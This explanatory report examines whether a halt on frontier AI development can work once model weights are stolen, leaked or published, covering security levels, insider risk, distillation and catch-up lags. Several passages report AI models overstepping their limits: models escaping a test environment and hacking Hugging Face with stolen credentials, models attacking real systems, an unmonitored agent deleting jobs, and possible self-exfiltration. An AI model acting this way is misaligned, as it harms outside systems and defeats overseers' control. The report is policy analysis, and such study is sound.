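# Halting frontier AI development after model weights have leaked or spread

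## What a halt stops and what it leaves running

A halt on frontier AI development is a voluntary or mandatory stop to the training and research that would make the most capable AI models more capable. People who want the option of a halt mainly want time to learn how to control such models and to set up oversight of them. But a halt restrains only those who obey it. This limit matters most once someone else has a copy of an advanced model, whether through theft, a leak or the developer's decision to publish it. The new holder can keep using the copy, and perhaps improve it, after the original developer has stopped development.

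### What a copy consists of

Today's AI models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts these numbers until the network does well on its training examples. Anyone who has the full set of weights and enough chips can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes how developers produce model weights in stages. Pre-training exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Post-training then refines the model through further training on chosen examples or by rewarding good outputs. It uses far less computing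 power, or "compute", but much more human labour. Running the finished model, for example to have a chatbot plan a trip, is called inference. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer during inference, and less from making models bigger. A ban only on giant pre-training runs would therefore leave developers two of the ways they have recently improved models.

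Making a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying one costs almost nothing. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for restraint on advanced AI, writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the best openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

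The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access through a website or a programming interface, so it can filter requests, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Open release broadens access to powerful tools and helps outside researchers, but the developer permanently gives up control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of policy on open-weight models, points out that developers cannot recall them and that users can get round the safeguards, either by fine-tuning (a light form of post-training) or by jailbreaking (wording requests so that the model ignores its restrictions). A thief who copies a closed-weight model gains the same freedom, though fewer people then hold a copy.

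### What a halt acts on, and through whom

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) presents compute as the main thing to act on. Authorities could track chips, gather them in registered data centres, cap the size of training runs or shut chip factories. They could also keep track of leading researchers, restrict the release of dangerous models, and forbid work on more efficient training methods, which let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips.

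Each kind of halt leaves something running. A cap on training leaves every finished model in use. Barnett's plan does this deliberately because people depend on existing systems, he judges them not to be catastrophically dangerous, and a halt that switched them off would lose far more support. Controls on data centres reach only the chips that inspectors know about. Restrictions on researchers would be much less effective once AI systems could carry out the research themselves. A halt on releases keeps new models from spreading but does not affect copies already out. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that where dangerous systems already exist, governments would have to turn to controlling inference, and measures aimed at training would matter less.

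The narrowest kind of halt is one a company imposes on itself. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that it also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and cut off its own researchers' access to it. This was a real halt, though a small one, and the weights still exist, OpenAI decides when to resume, and no rival had to pause.

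National governments have more power. Nolan reports that, over the same summer, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with US export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Both interventions restricted access to finished models, but neither stopped a training run. US officials also have no comparable power over developers in other countries.

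Only a treaty could bind several states at once. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow new frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). The draft treaty outlined in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would cover clusters with as little computing power as 16 Nvidia H100 chips. No such treaty is in force. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. President Trump made clear that he wanted little more, telling reporters, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

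### Who has promised what

Two documents from 2026 come up often in talk of a slowdown, and it is easy to take them for more than they are.

On 28 July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier"; Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signers write that their companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The blogger thezvi reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that it asks for such tools to be prepared and does not call for a change in the pace of development now. Peter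 Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Support was uneven across companies. According to a count that thezvi quotes, which used LinkedIn figures for workforce size, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent. Neither the endorsements nor the signatures oblige anyone to act. The signers addressed a government because they think a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals.

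The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has weightier names on it. Trump signed it on 29 September with executives of six American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general.) The companies accept four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

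- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they uncover.

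Good auditing could give a company a reason to stop, but nothing in the four layers makes it stop. A signatory could satisfy all four and begin a larger training run the next day. The signatories hold that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Earlier that day, Trump had promised never to "stifle" the technology.

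So at the end of 2026, neither document requires any developer to halt. If the six companies added that requirement to their accord, the requirement would still not cover developers outside the United States, or anyone anywhere who had merely obtained a copy of the companies' weights.

### The argument in four premises

The case that spread weights defeat a halt can be put like this:

1. Nobody can recall copies of a model's weights once they have left the developer's control.
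2. At least one holder of a copy lies outside the halt.
3. That holder can do serious harm with the model, or can develop it into a more dangerous one.
4. The holder will do so before the halt has achieved its purpose.

Therefore the halt will not prevent the danger that led people to call for it.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true. People who say it is "too late" to halt often establish the first, which is the easiest, and assume the other three.

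There is strong evidence that model weights are very hard to recall once released. Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He argues that even a developer who deleted its own model could not prove it to a suspicious rival state, because ordinary training scatters copies of the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions. If only a small group had the weights, he allows that authorities might stop them from spreading further, although they would struggle to confirm that no other copy existed. Containment may therefore be more feasible after a theft by one intelligence service than after thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

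Whether a halt covers every holder of leaked weights depends on which states join and whether they comply. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes an agreement between the NATO states and China, and assumes that the remaining non-signatories have a much smaller but not negligible ability to develop frontier AI. It also considers it likely that every state able to house frontier development would eventually sign. Even then, a holder outside the agreement could still run a stolen model, because this takes far fewer chips than building one. Signatories may also cheat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full text of MIRI's proposal, lists secret state projects inside member countries among the things that could wreck the agreement.

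The third premise, about what a holder can do, depends more than the others on which model has spread. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to build another that does, or if somebody could modify it to do either. He does not think existing systems meet this definition. If he is right, the premise is false for every model that has spread so far, at least for harm on that scale, and a halt called today could still work despite the copies already in circulation. The Hugging Face break-in casts some doubt on his judgement. Two OpenAI models, one of them already released to customers, found an unknown software flaw and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, so the harm was serious but not catastrophic. Someone holding such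 weights might try to cause the same kind of harm on purpose.

How long a halt must last depends on its purpose, which its advocates do not always specify. The July signers want time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but do not say how much. The proposed treaty would keep restrictions in place until, among other conditions, research on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) had years of success behind it. If an outsider needed two years to turn a copied model into something dangerous, they would be too late to undermine a six-month pause but would have ample time to undermine a ten-year one.

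### Misuse and further development

The third premise has an "or" in it, and the dangers on either side of that word respond very differently to a halt.

A halt on development does not stop the misuse of a model that has already leaked. Someone with a copy can run it, probably after removing its safeguards, to break into networks or get help with a biological weapon, for example. This takes a few chips and no further progress in AI, so the model would run exactly as before even if every laboratory in the world stopped work the day after the leak. It would be unfair to count such misuse as a failure of the halt, which could at most have kept a more capable model from leaking later.

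The other danger is that the holder develops a more dangerous model. That takes skilled people and time as well as a copy of the weights, and any large training run also takes a great many chips, which are hard to hide and which governments can try to control. A halt may therefore still do a lot to prevent it, even after the weights have leaked. Evidence about one danger is little help in judging the other. A criminal gang that commits fraud with a leaked model has not shown that it could train a successor, and a state with large data centres may be well placed to improve a stolen model even if it has no wish to misuse it.

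Running a model would also be a way of developing the next one if the model could do AI research on its own. Barnett expects such a model to drive rapid progress in training methods through inference alone, which a cap on training runs would not cover. Governments would have to monitor what even small clusters were computing. Barnett doubts that they could, and concludes that it would be far easier never to train such a model.

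## How model weights leave their developer's control

A developer can lose sole control of a model's weights in four ways. Outsiders can steal them, an insider can take or leak them, the developer can publish them, or the model can copy itself to machines elsewhere. No one can recall the copy afterwards in any of these cases. The number of new holders ranges from one to many thousands, and sometimes the developer never learns that a copy exists.

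### Theft by outsiders

Most public discussion of weight theft uses the vocabulary of *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior people at frontier AI companies and six national security officials who specialise in information security. It lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways to get at the weights, including software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery, compromised suppliers and a military takeover of the site. Attackers had already used the great majority of these against real organisations, though not necessarily against AI companies.

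The list also includes distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs. This copies the model's ability without copying its weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies accused six China-based firms of distillation, so the accusation is not evidence of weight theft.

The experts rated, from one to five, how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed by each of 38 routes in a single operation. They judged eight routes infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least some state attackers, so a company that plans only for criminals could easily overlook them. The scores are rounded opinions, and the experts agreed much less about strong attackers than about weak ones. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the attackers who could do most to undermine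 a halt.

RAND matched the five classes of attacker with five security levels (SLs):

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Two |
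| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | Four |
| SL5 | Most of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Eight |

RAND said that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, but it did not grade individual companies. Some of the necessary changes could take years. The experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

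A foreign intelligence service that stole a set of weights would probably keep them to itself, at least at first. Announcing the theft would prompt the victim to fix the security weakness and would invite retaliation, and sharing the weights would give away the advantage. A criminal gang might sell or post copies, and the number of holders could then grow quickly.

Either kind of thief might go unnoticed. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. In the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attributed to Russian foreign intelligence, intruders with access to government departments and large technology companies went undetected for about 14 months.

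The size of the weights gives the developer some protection. Frontier models take up terabytes, and a transfer that large is slow and conspicuous if the company limits how fast data can leave its network. Compressing the weights weakens this protection by making them easier to steal (Brown et al., 2026).

### Where the laboratories stand now

No official table shows which security level each company has reached. Thiergart, in the talk *Security*, estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, and noted that nobody states this publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. These are outsiders' estimates, but they agree that the companies are not ready for a serious attempt by a capable state to steal their weights.

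Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes a programme meant to protect weights against most non-state attackers. It explicitly excludes state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these insiders as anyone with persistent access to systems that process the weights, or anyone who can request temporary access, so an ordinary engineer with the right permissions would qualify. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so rating Anthropic at "roughly SL3" looks a little generous.

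The company's August report did not claim that this protection extended to state attackers. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet withstand sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is. This is the clearest recent public statement about the leading laboratories as a group, although Anthropic cannot know its rivals' defences in detail. Anthropic's report lists ten controls, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to weights, but the company redacted the caveats on six of them.

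Anthropic also expects protecting model weights to get harder. It is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences, with better models helping attackers too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that the best models' capabilities may now rival those of some of the most sophisticated hacking groups. Security that would have stopped a criminal gang in 2024 might not stop the same gang using such a model. The third trend that ai.rud.is reports from the document is that stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison as companies verify customers more strictly and make distillation harder.

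A halt would probably make model weights more attractive to steal. Normally, a stolen model falls behind within months as developers release better ones. If the leading developers stop, a stolen copy stays at or near the frontier for as long as the halt lasts, and thieves have that whole period to attempt the theft. However, the developers' security teams also have that time to work on protecting existing models, without constantly having new ones to secure.

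Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Dario Amodei said the main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

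Anthropic will not reach SL5, the top level in RAND's security framework, in six weeks. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of July 2027 for most of a long list of security improvements. In May 2026 the company doubted that the isolated networks SL5 requires would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on physical security to match. It still says it cannot promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

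### Insiders

The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some thought the weights could be secured only by cutting that number to the low tens. Others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to let people use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult, so that researchers can still run experiments on a model.

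The insider's motive largely determines where the weights end up. An employee bribed or threatened by a foreign intelligence service delivers them to one state, with much the same outcome as a successful hack. An employee who believes that everyone should have the model may post it online, and thousands of people could have copies within days. The developer would soon hear about a public leak, though it might never identify the leaker. A quiet handover could go unnoticed if the employee was already authorized to use the weights, because the access would look like ordinary work.

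Insiders can also work for other companies, such as cloud providers that host models for customers and suppliers that connect to a developer's systems. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. According to ai.rud.is, they could reach that model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had touched the weights. Revoking the key was enough because the contractors could only use the model on machines that Anthropic controlled. If they had copied the weights, revoking the key would not have stopped them from running the model elsewhere.

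### Publication

A developer that chooses to publish its weights knows when it lost control of them, but not who has them. Anyone can download the files, pass them on or host them on another site, and people who already have them need never contact the developer. The developer can take down its own download page and change the licence for later versions, but neither step removes the copies people already have. RAND excludes published models from its study because guarding any particular copy has no value once a model is public.

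Running a published or stolen model requires no permission or signal from the company that made it. A thief may be the only new holder of a stolen model, but nobody can list everyone who has a published one.

In a limited release, a developer gives the weights only to selected researchers or customers. The developer knows who first received them, but it relies on each recipient to keep them secure and not pass them on.

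### A model copying itself out

The fourth route is that an AI system with enough skill and access might transfer its own weights to machines that its developer does not control. Anthropic assessed this risk, which it called "self-exfiltration", in February 2026. The owner of the receiving machines might then hold the weights, perhaps unknowingly, or effectively nobody might. The model could make more copies of itself if it found more computing power. A government might be able to shut down individual machines, but it could not be sure that it had found them all.

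No frontier model is publicly known to have escaped in this sense, although several incidents in the summer of 2026 sound similar. OpenAI called its models' July intrusion at Hugging Face an "unprecedented cyber incident" (O'Brien, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026), and *AISN #78* describes models that "escape" internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). But a model can act over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers, and no known account of the Hugging Face intrusion reports that either model's weights left OpenAI.

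Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes to a misconfigured test environment that let them reach the internet. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests. The UK AI Security Institute ran a separate challenge 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. According to ai.rud.is, the models took unsanctioned action against real targets in ten of those runs. These results show that current models can and sometimes do attack outside systems when their safeguards are off, but not that a model could get its own weights past a developer's defences or would try to.

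A developer might not notice a model trying to copy weights out. Limits on outgoing data would slow a model as much as a human thief, and Anthropic expects the security monitoring it designed to catch outside hackers and malicious employees to constrain models to some extent, but that monitoring doesn't cover everything. ai.rud.is describes an incident in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and neither the agent nor the helpers it started were under automated monitoring. One of the helpers deleted a large number of other jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent made an innocent mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. Copying files would do less obvious damage, so it would be harder to notice.

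### The record so far

The best-known leak of a leading model is still that of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had been offering to approved researchers. In March 2023, about a week after Meta announced the model, someone put the weights online for anyone to download. RAND considers this a definite case of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. It also mentions an arguable second case, a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Both companies had already shared the weights, Meta with researchers and Mistral with early customers, so these cases are weak evidence of how well a laboratory can guard weights that it never shares.

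As of early December 2026, no government or developer is known to have confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. Itay Knaan Harpaz, a technology executive who wants a moratorium on new AI chips, made a stronger claim in April: "No frontier model weights have been stolen—yet" (Knaan Harpaz, *We need a hardware moratorium now*, 2026). The incidents made public since then involved access to models or misbehaviour by them, with no confirmed loss of weights. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor credible concern about one caused Anthropic's delay.

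Nobody outside the intelligence services can know whether Knaan Harpaz's flat statement is true. If a capable state had stolen weights in 2025, it would not have announced the theft, and the victim might not have noticed. A victim that did notice might still have kept quiet. Harpaz himself points out that OpenAI did not disclose a breach of its internal systems in 2023. The lack of reported thefts is decent evidence that nobody has posted a leading closed model on the open internet, because people would have noticed, but it is weak evidence that no state has a copy.

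### Secret theft and open publication

Stolen weights can undermine a halt without its members knowing. Suppose that the leading developers agree to stop for two years, believing that their nearest rival outside the halt is nine months behind. Amodei estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. If the rival's intelligence service steals the best model on the first day, the gap between their best models disappears at once. The rival may still lack the methods used to train the model, which a later RAND study treats as a separate security problem, but it has data centres, engineers and a strong reason to continue. Unaware of the theft, the members of the halt keep planning as if they were nine months ahead. They see no reason to tighten chip controls or shorten their timetable, and they may not discover the mistake until the rival reveals a better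 model.

Anthropic writes in its position on open-weight models that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to China's military. A stolen model in the same hands would pose much the same problem as one a rival built itself, because the problem depends on who has the model and whether anyone else knows.

Publishing the weights gives a rival the model, but governments would know that day that everyone had it. They could test the model, warn hospitals and banks about attacks it made easier, and reconsider how long the halt could usefully last. Most of the new holders would have too few chips to train a successor, but some would misuse the model, and no agreement could cover them all. Support for the halt might also fall, because restricted companies would see the public using a model as good as the ones they had stopped improving.

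Secret theft by a well-equipped state is probably more likely than publication to lead to a more capable model, because the state can exploit the weights and secrecy delays any response. Publication carries a greater risk of misuse, because only one of the thousands of people who obtain the weights needs to be reckless or malicious. Stolen weights can also spread further if the thief sells them, loses them to a second thief or publishes them.

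The possibility of an undetected theft can also make a halt harder to agree on and maintain. A government considering a halt cannot rule out that a rival already holds its companies' best weights, and the rival cannot prove that it does not. Officials who suspect a theft, even wrongly, may refuse to join a halt or abandon one already in force.

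## How soon others catch up when the leading developers stop

If the leading developers halt, rivals who keep working will eventually catch up, even if nobody steals the leaders' models. How long that takes depends on how far behind the rivals were when the leaders stopped and how fast they progress afterwards. If the leaders' best model leaks, whoever obtains it can match them without that delay.

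### How far behind the followers are

Analysts usually measure the gap between followers and leading developers in time. They give many models the same tests, take a follower's score, and find the date when a leading model first reached it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 337. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model is released. None had been by 3 December, so the lag was then 93 days, or about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the three-month figure depends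 on a single Chinese company.

Averages smooth out these jumps. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a broad index of AI capability, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in scores is about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI comparison found a lag of three months.

The lag is longer for hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index built from cybersecurity tests. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the same gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs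 comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then reported that Kimi did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. That is a lag of five months, from June to November, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts the United States about seven months ahead of China. Finke takes the figure from other work and uses it as a planning assumption. Because the comparison is between countries, a Chinese model that its developer keeps closed counts towards China's score, and Amazon's Ergo counts towards America's.

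### Why the figures differ, and which to believe

The estimates differ partly because they were made at different times. Barry's figure, for example, predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and a new model can immediately shorten the lag by weeks.

The choice of tests probably matters more. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points. Open models are roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see.

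A benchmark is a fixed set of problems. If the problems are public, a developer can train on them, by accident or on purpose, or tune its model to that style of problem. The model's score then rises faster than its ability on unfamiliar work. Leaders can do this too, but followers have a clear target to match and more to gain from appearing to have caught up. Followers will also seem to catch up on old benchmarks once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, because the leaders' scores can then barely rise.

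Estimates of how far Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed the frontier at its release in July 2024 differ widely. Raschka puts the lag at 71 days, but Raschka's chart starts in May 2024, about 71 days before the release, which may be why it shows no longer lag. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that scores each period's models against the best result of that period, finds that open models only caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had launched in early 2023, when Llama 3.1 405B came out. It finds that they did not match GPT-4o until the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

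Forecasts of the lag are even less reliable. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin extended the trend on one Artificial Analysis index and projected that open models would catch up on 3 December. The same post found that the lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, by Raschka's count, the lag was 93 days.

All of these comparisons also leave out models that nobody outside the company can test. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had been running Fable 5.1 internally for two months (an invented figure) before its launch, Kimi's lag in December would have been five months instead of three. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's recent safety steps include pausing model launches, so the hidden part of the lag may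 be growing. Followers also have unreleased models, but a company trying to prove that it has caught up has less reason to withhold its best one.

Three months is therefore nearer to the shortest plausible lag than to the most likely one. The cybersecurity tests suggest a lag closer to six months, and the private benchmarks suggest a longer one.

### The time to reach a frozen frontier

Suppose that every leading developer stops on the same day. A follower with a lag of three months stands where the leaders stood three months ago. If the lag has been steady, the follower has been moving as fast as they have, and it needs another three months to cover the same ground. If it slows down, it needs proportionately longer:

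time to reach the frozen frontier = lag ÷ pace

A pace of 1 means the follower moves as fast as it did before the halt, and 0.5 means half as fast. The table gives the result in months.

| Lag on the day of the halt | Full pace | Half pace | Quarter pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months (best open-weight model, general tests) | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Seven months (China behind the United States) | 7 | 14 | 28 |
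| None (the follower has the leaders' best weights) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A follower that has the frontier model itself has already caught up, whatever its pace, so a leak eliminates the delay a halt would otherwise have created. A leak therefore does the most damage where a halt would have worked best. It eliminates three months of delay if the follower was close behind and moving fast, but more than two years if the follower was seven months behind and had slowed to a quarter of its pace.

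The zeros cover only the abilities of the model, not the methods and experience needed to go further.

Other developers may take longer than their current lag to catch up, because the leaders made their last few months of progress with growing help from AI systems in their own research and with far more chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese developers have kept within a few months of the leaders despite having too few chips throughout. A halt would not by itself worsen that shortage, but it might deprive them of the leaders' models as a source of training data.

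### Distillation and the missing teacher

A follower that wants to distil a leading model signs up for access, often through many accounts, and sends the model a very large number of questions and tasks. It discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce the good ones. The leading model, known as the teacher, may have needed costly trial and error to learn to fix a certain kind of software fault, but the follower's model can learn this from worked examples at much lower cost.

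US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling US models on an industrial scale in 2026. The argument over how much those firms depend on distillation grew sharper in the autumn. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary whose title asks whether the new Kimi has saved face for the country's models, reports that Anthropic had complained again and strengthened its defences, and that OpenAI had published its first report on its measures against distillation. Chinese companies then went two months without a notable release, and many people concluded that they had stalled because they could no longer distil US models.

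Moonshot replied that the jump in performance of Kimi K3, the model that had caused a stir in the summer, came from original work on its architecture and not from copying another model. The company said it had changed, for example, how the weights are adjusted during training and how the model divides work among specialised parts. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro, launched on 24 October, improved on K3 even though the American defences were in place, and calls this the clearest counterexample to the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of software work, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

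Raschka's figures give this some support. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out and K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind, so the lag shortened after access became harder. But this compares only two releases from one company. Moonshot could have trained on answers that somebody collected before the defences were in place, and outsiders don't know how well those defences work. The architectural changes don't resolve the question either, because a developer can invent a better design and still train the model on another model's answers.

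In a comment on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay, RogerDearnaley instead suggests that Chinese companies have started to fall behind as distillation gets harder, and that American companies now worry less about them catching up. Published estimates of the lag do not show this so far. AISI sees a roughly constant gap in cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's average has moved by only a month. The evidence rules out total dependence on distillation, at least for Moonshot, but distillation may still account for a good part of the followers' speed.

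Most proposed halts stop the training of new models but leave finished ones on sale. Followers could therefore go on distilling the best existing model until they came close to its level. Only then would they run out of help, since nobody would be releasing anything better. 佘 sets out to rebut the argument that distillation helps a company catch up but cannot make it the leader. If that argument is right, a halt would do little to slow followers until they reached the level of the best existing model, and perhaps a lot to slow them after that. To slow them before that point as well, the leaders would have to restrict access to the models they already sell.

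A leak would undo that restriction too, because someone with the weights can question the model as often as their chips allow.

Money could speed followers up or slow them down. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users, and that the long-run prospects of open models depend more on economics than on ability. A halt on training would stop the leaders from using that feedback. If their products then stood still while a rival's improved, customers and investors would have reason to switch to the rival, which could then hire more staff and buy more chips. The rival could therefore progress faster than before the halt. At twice its earlier pace, a follower three months behind would catch up in six weeks.

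### What a partial pause buys

The smallest pause is by one company, and it delays the frontier by a few months at best, because American frontier companies are rarely further apart than that. If the company was not in the lead, its pause does not delay the frontier at all. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on models after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Days before, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

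MIRI's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The estimate dates from November 2025 and still falls within the range of current lags. In the formula, it corresponds to a follower that starts six months behind and continues at full pace.

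According to the proposal, if China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest actor would catch up "likely in a couple of years". This estimate is much less well supported than the one for China, because a long record of test scores shows how close Chinese models are to American ones, while no third country has followed the frontier closely enough to show a steady pace that could be projected. The proposal also stresses that nobody knows how far today's frontier is from superintelligence, so an actor that caught up might still have a long way to go.

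Acquiring chips could shorten those two years. Finke imagines a state that is outside an agreement and well behind its members, but then acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest now planned at gigawatt scale should take twelve. Finke therefore recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing, so that the others have time to stay ahead of such a state. That notice period assumes that the state still has to train its model. If it already held leaked weights, it could have a frontier model running before the data centre was finished.

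The broader the pause, the more a leak can shorten the time others need to catch up. If only the United States has stopped, a leak to a Chinese developer removes about six months. If China has stopped too, a leak to whoever is third could remove a couple of years, though that actor would also be the least able to build on what it got.

### Anthropic's six weeks

A company that declares a pause can also stop too little of its own work. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run is the best-documented case. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. It does look substantial against a three-month lag, because a follower working at full pace would close almost half the gap in that time.

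Forecasters at the AI Futures Project came to a very different figure. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

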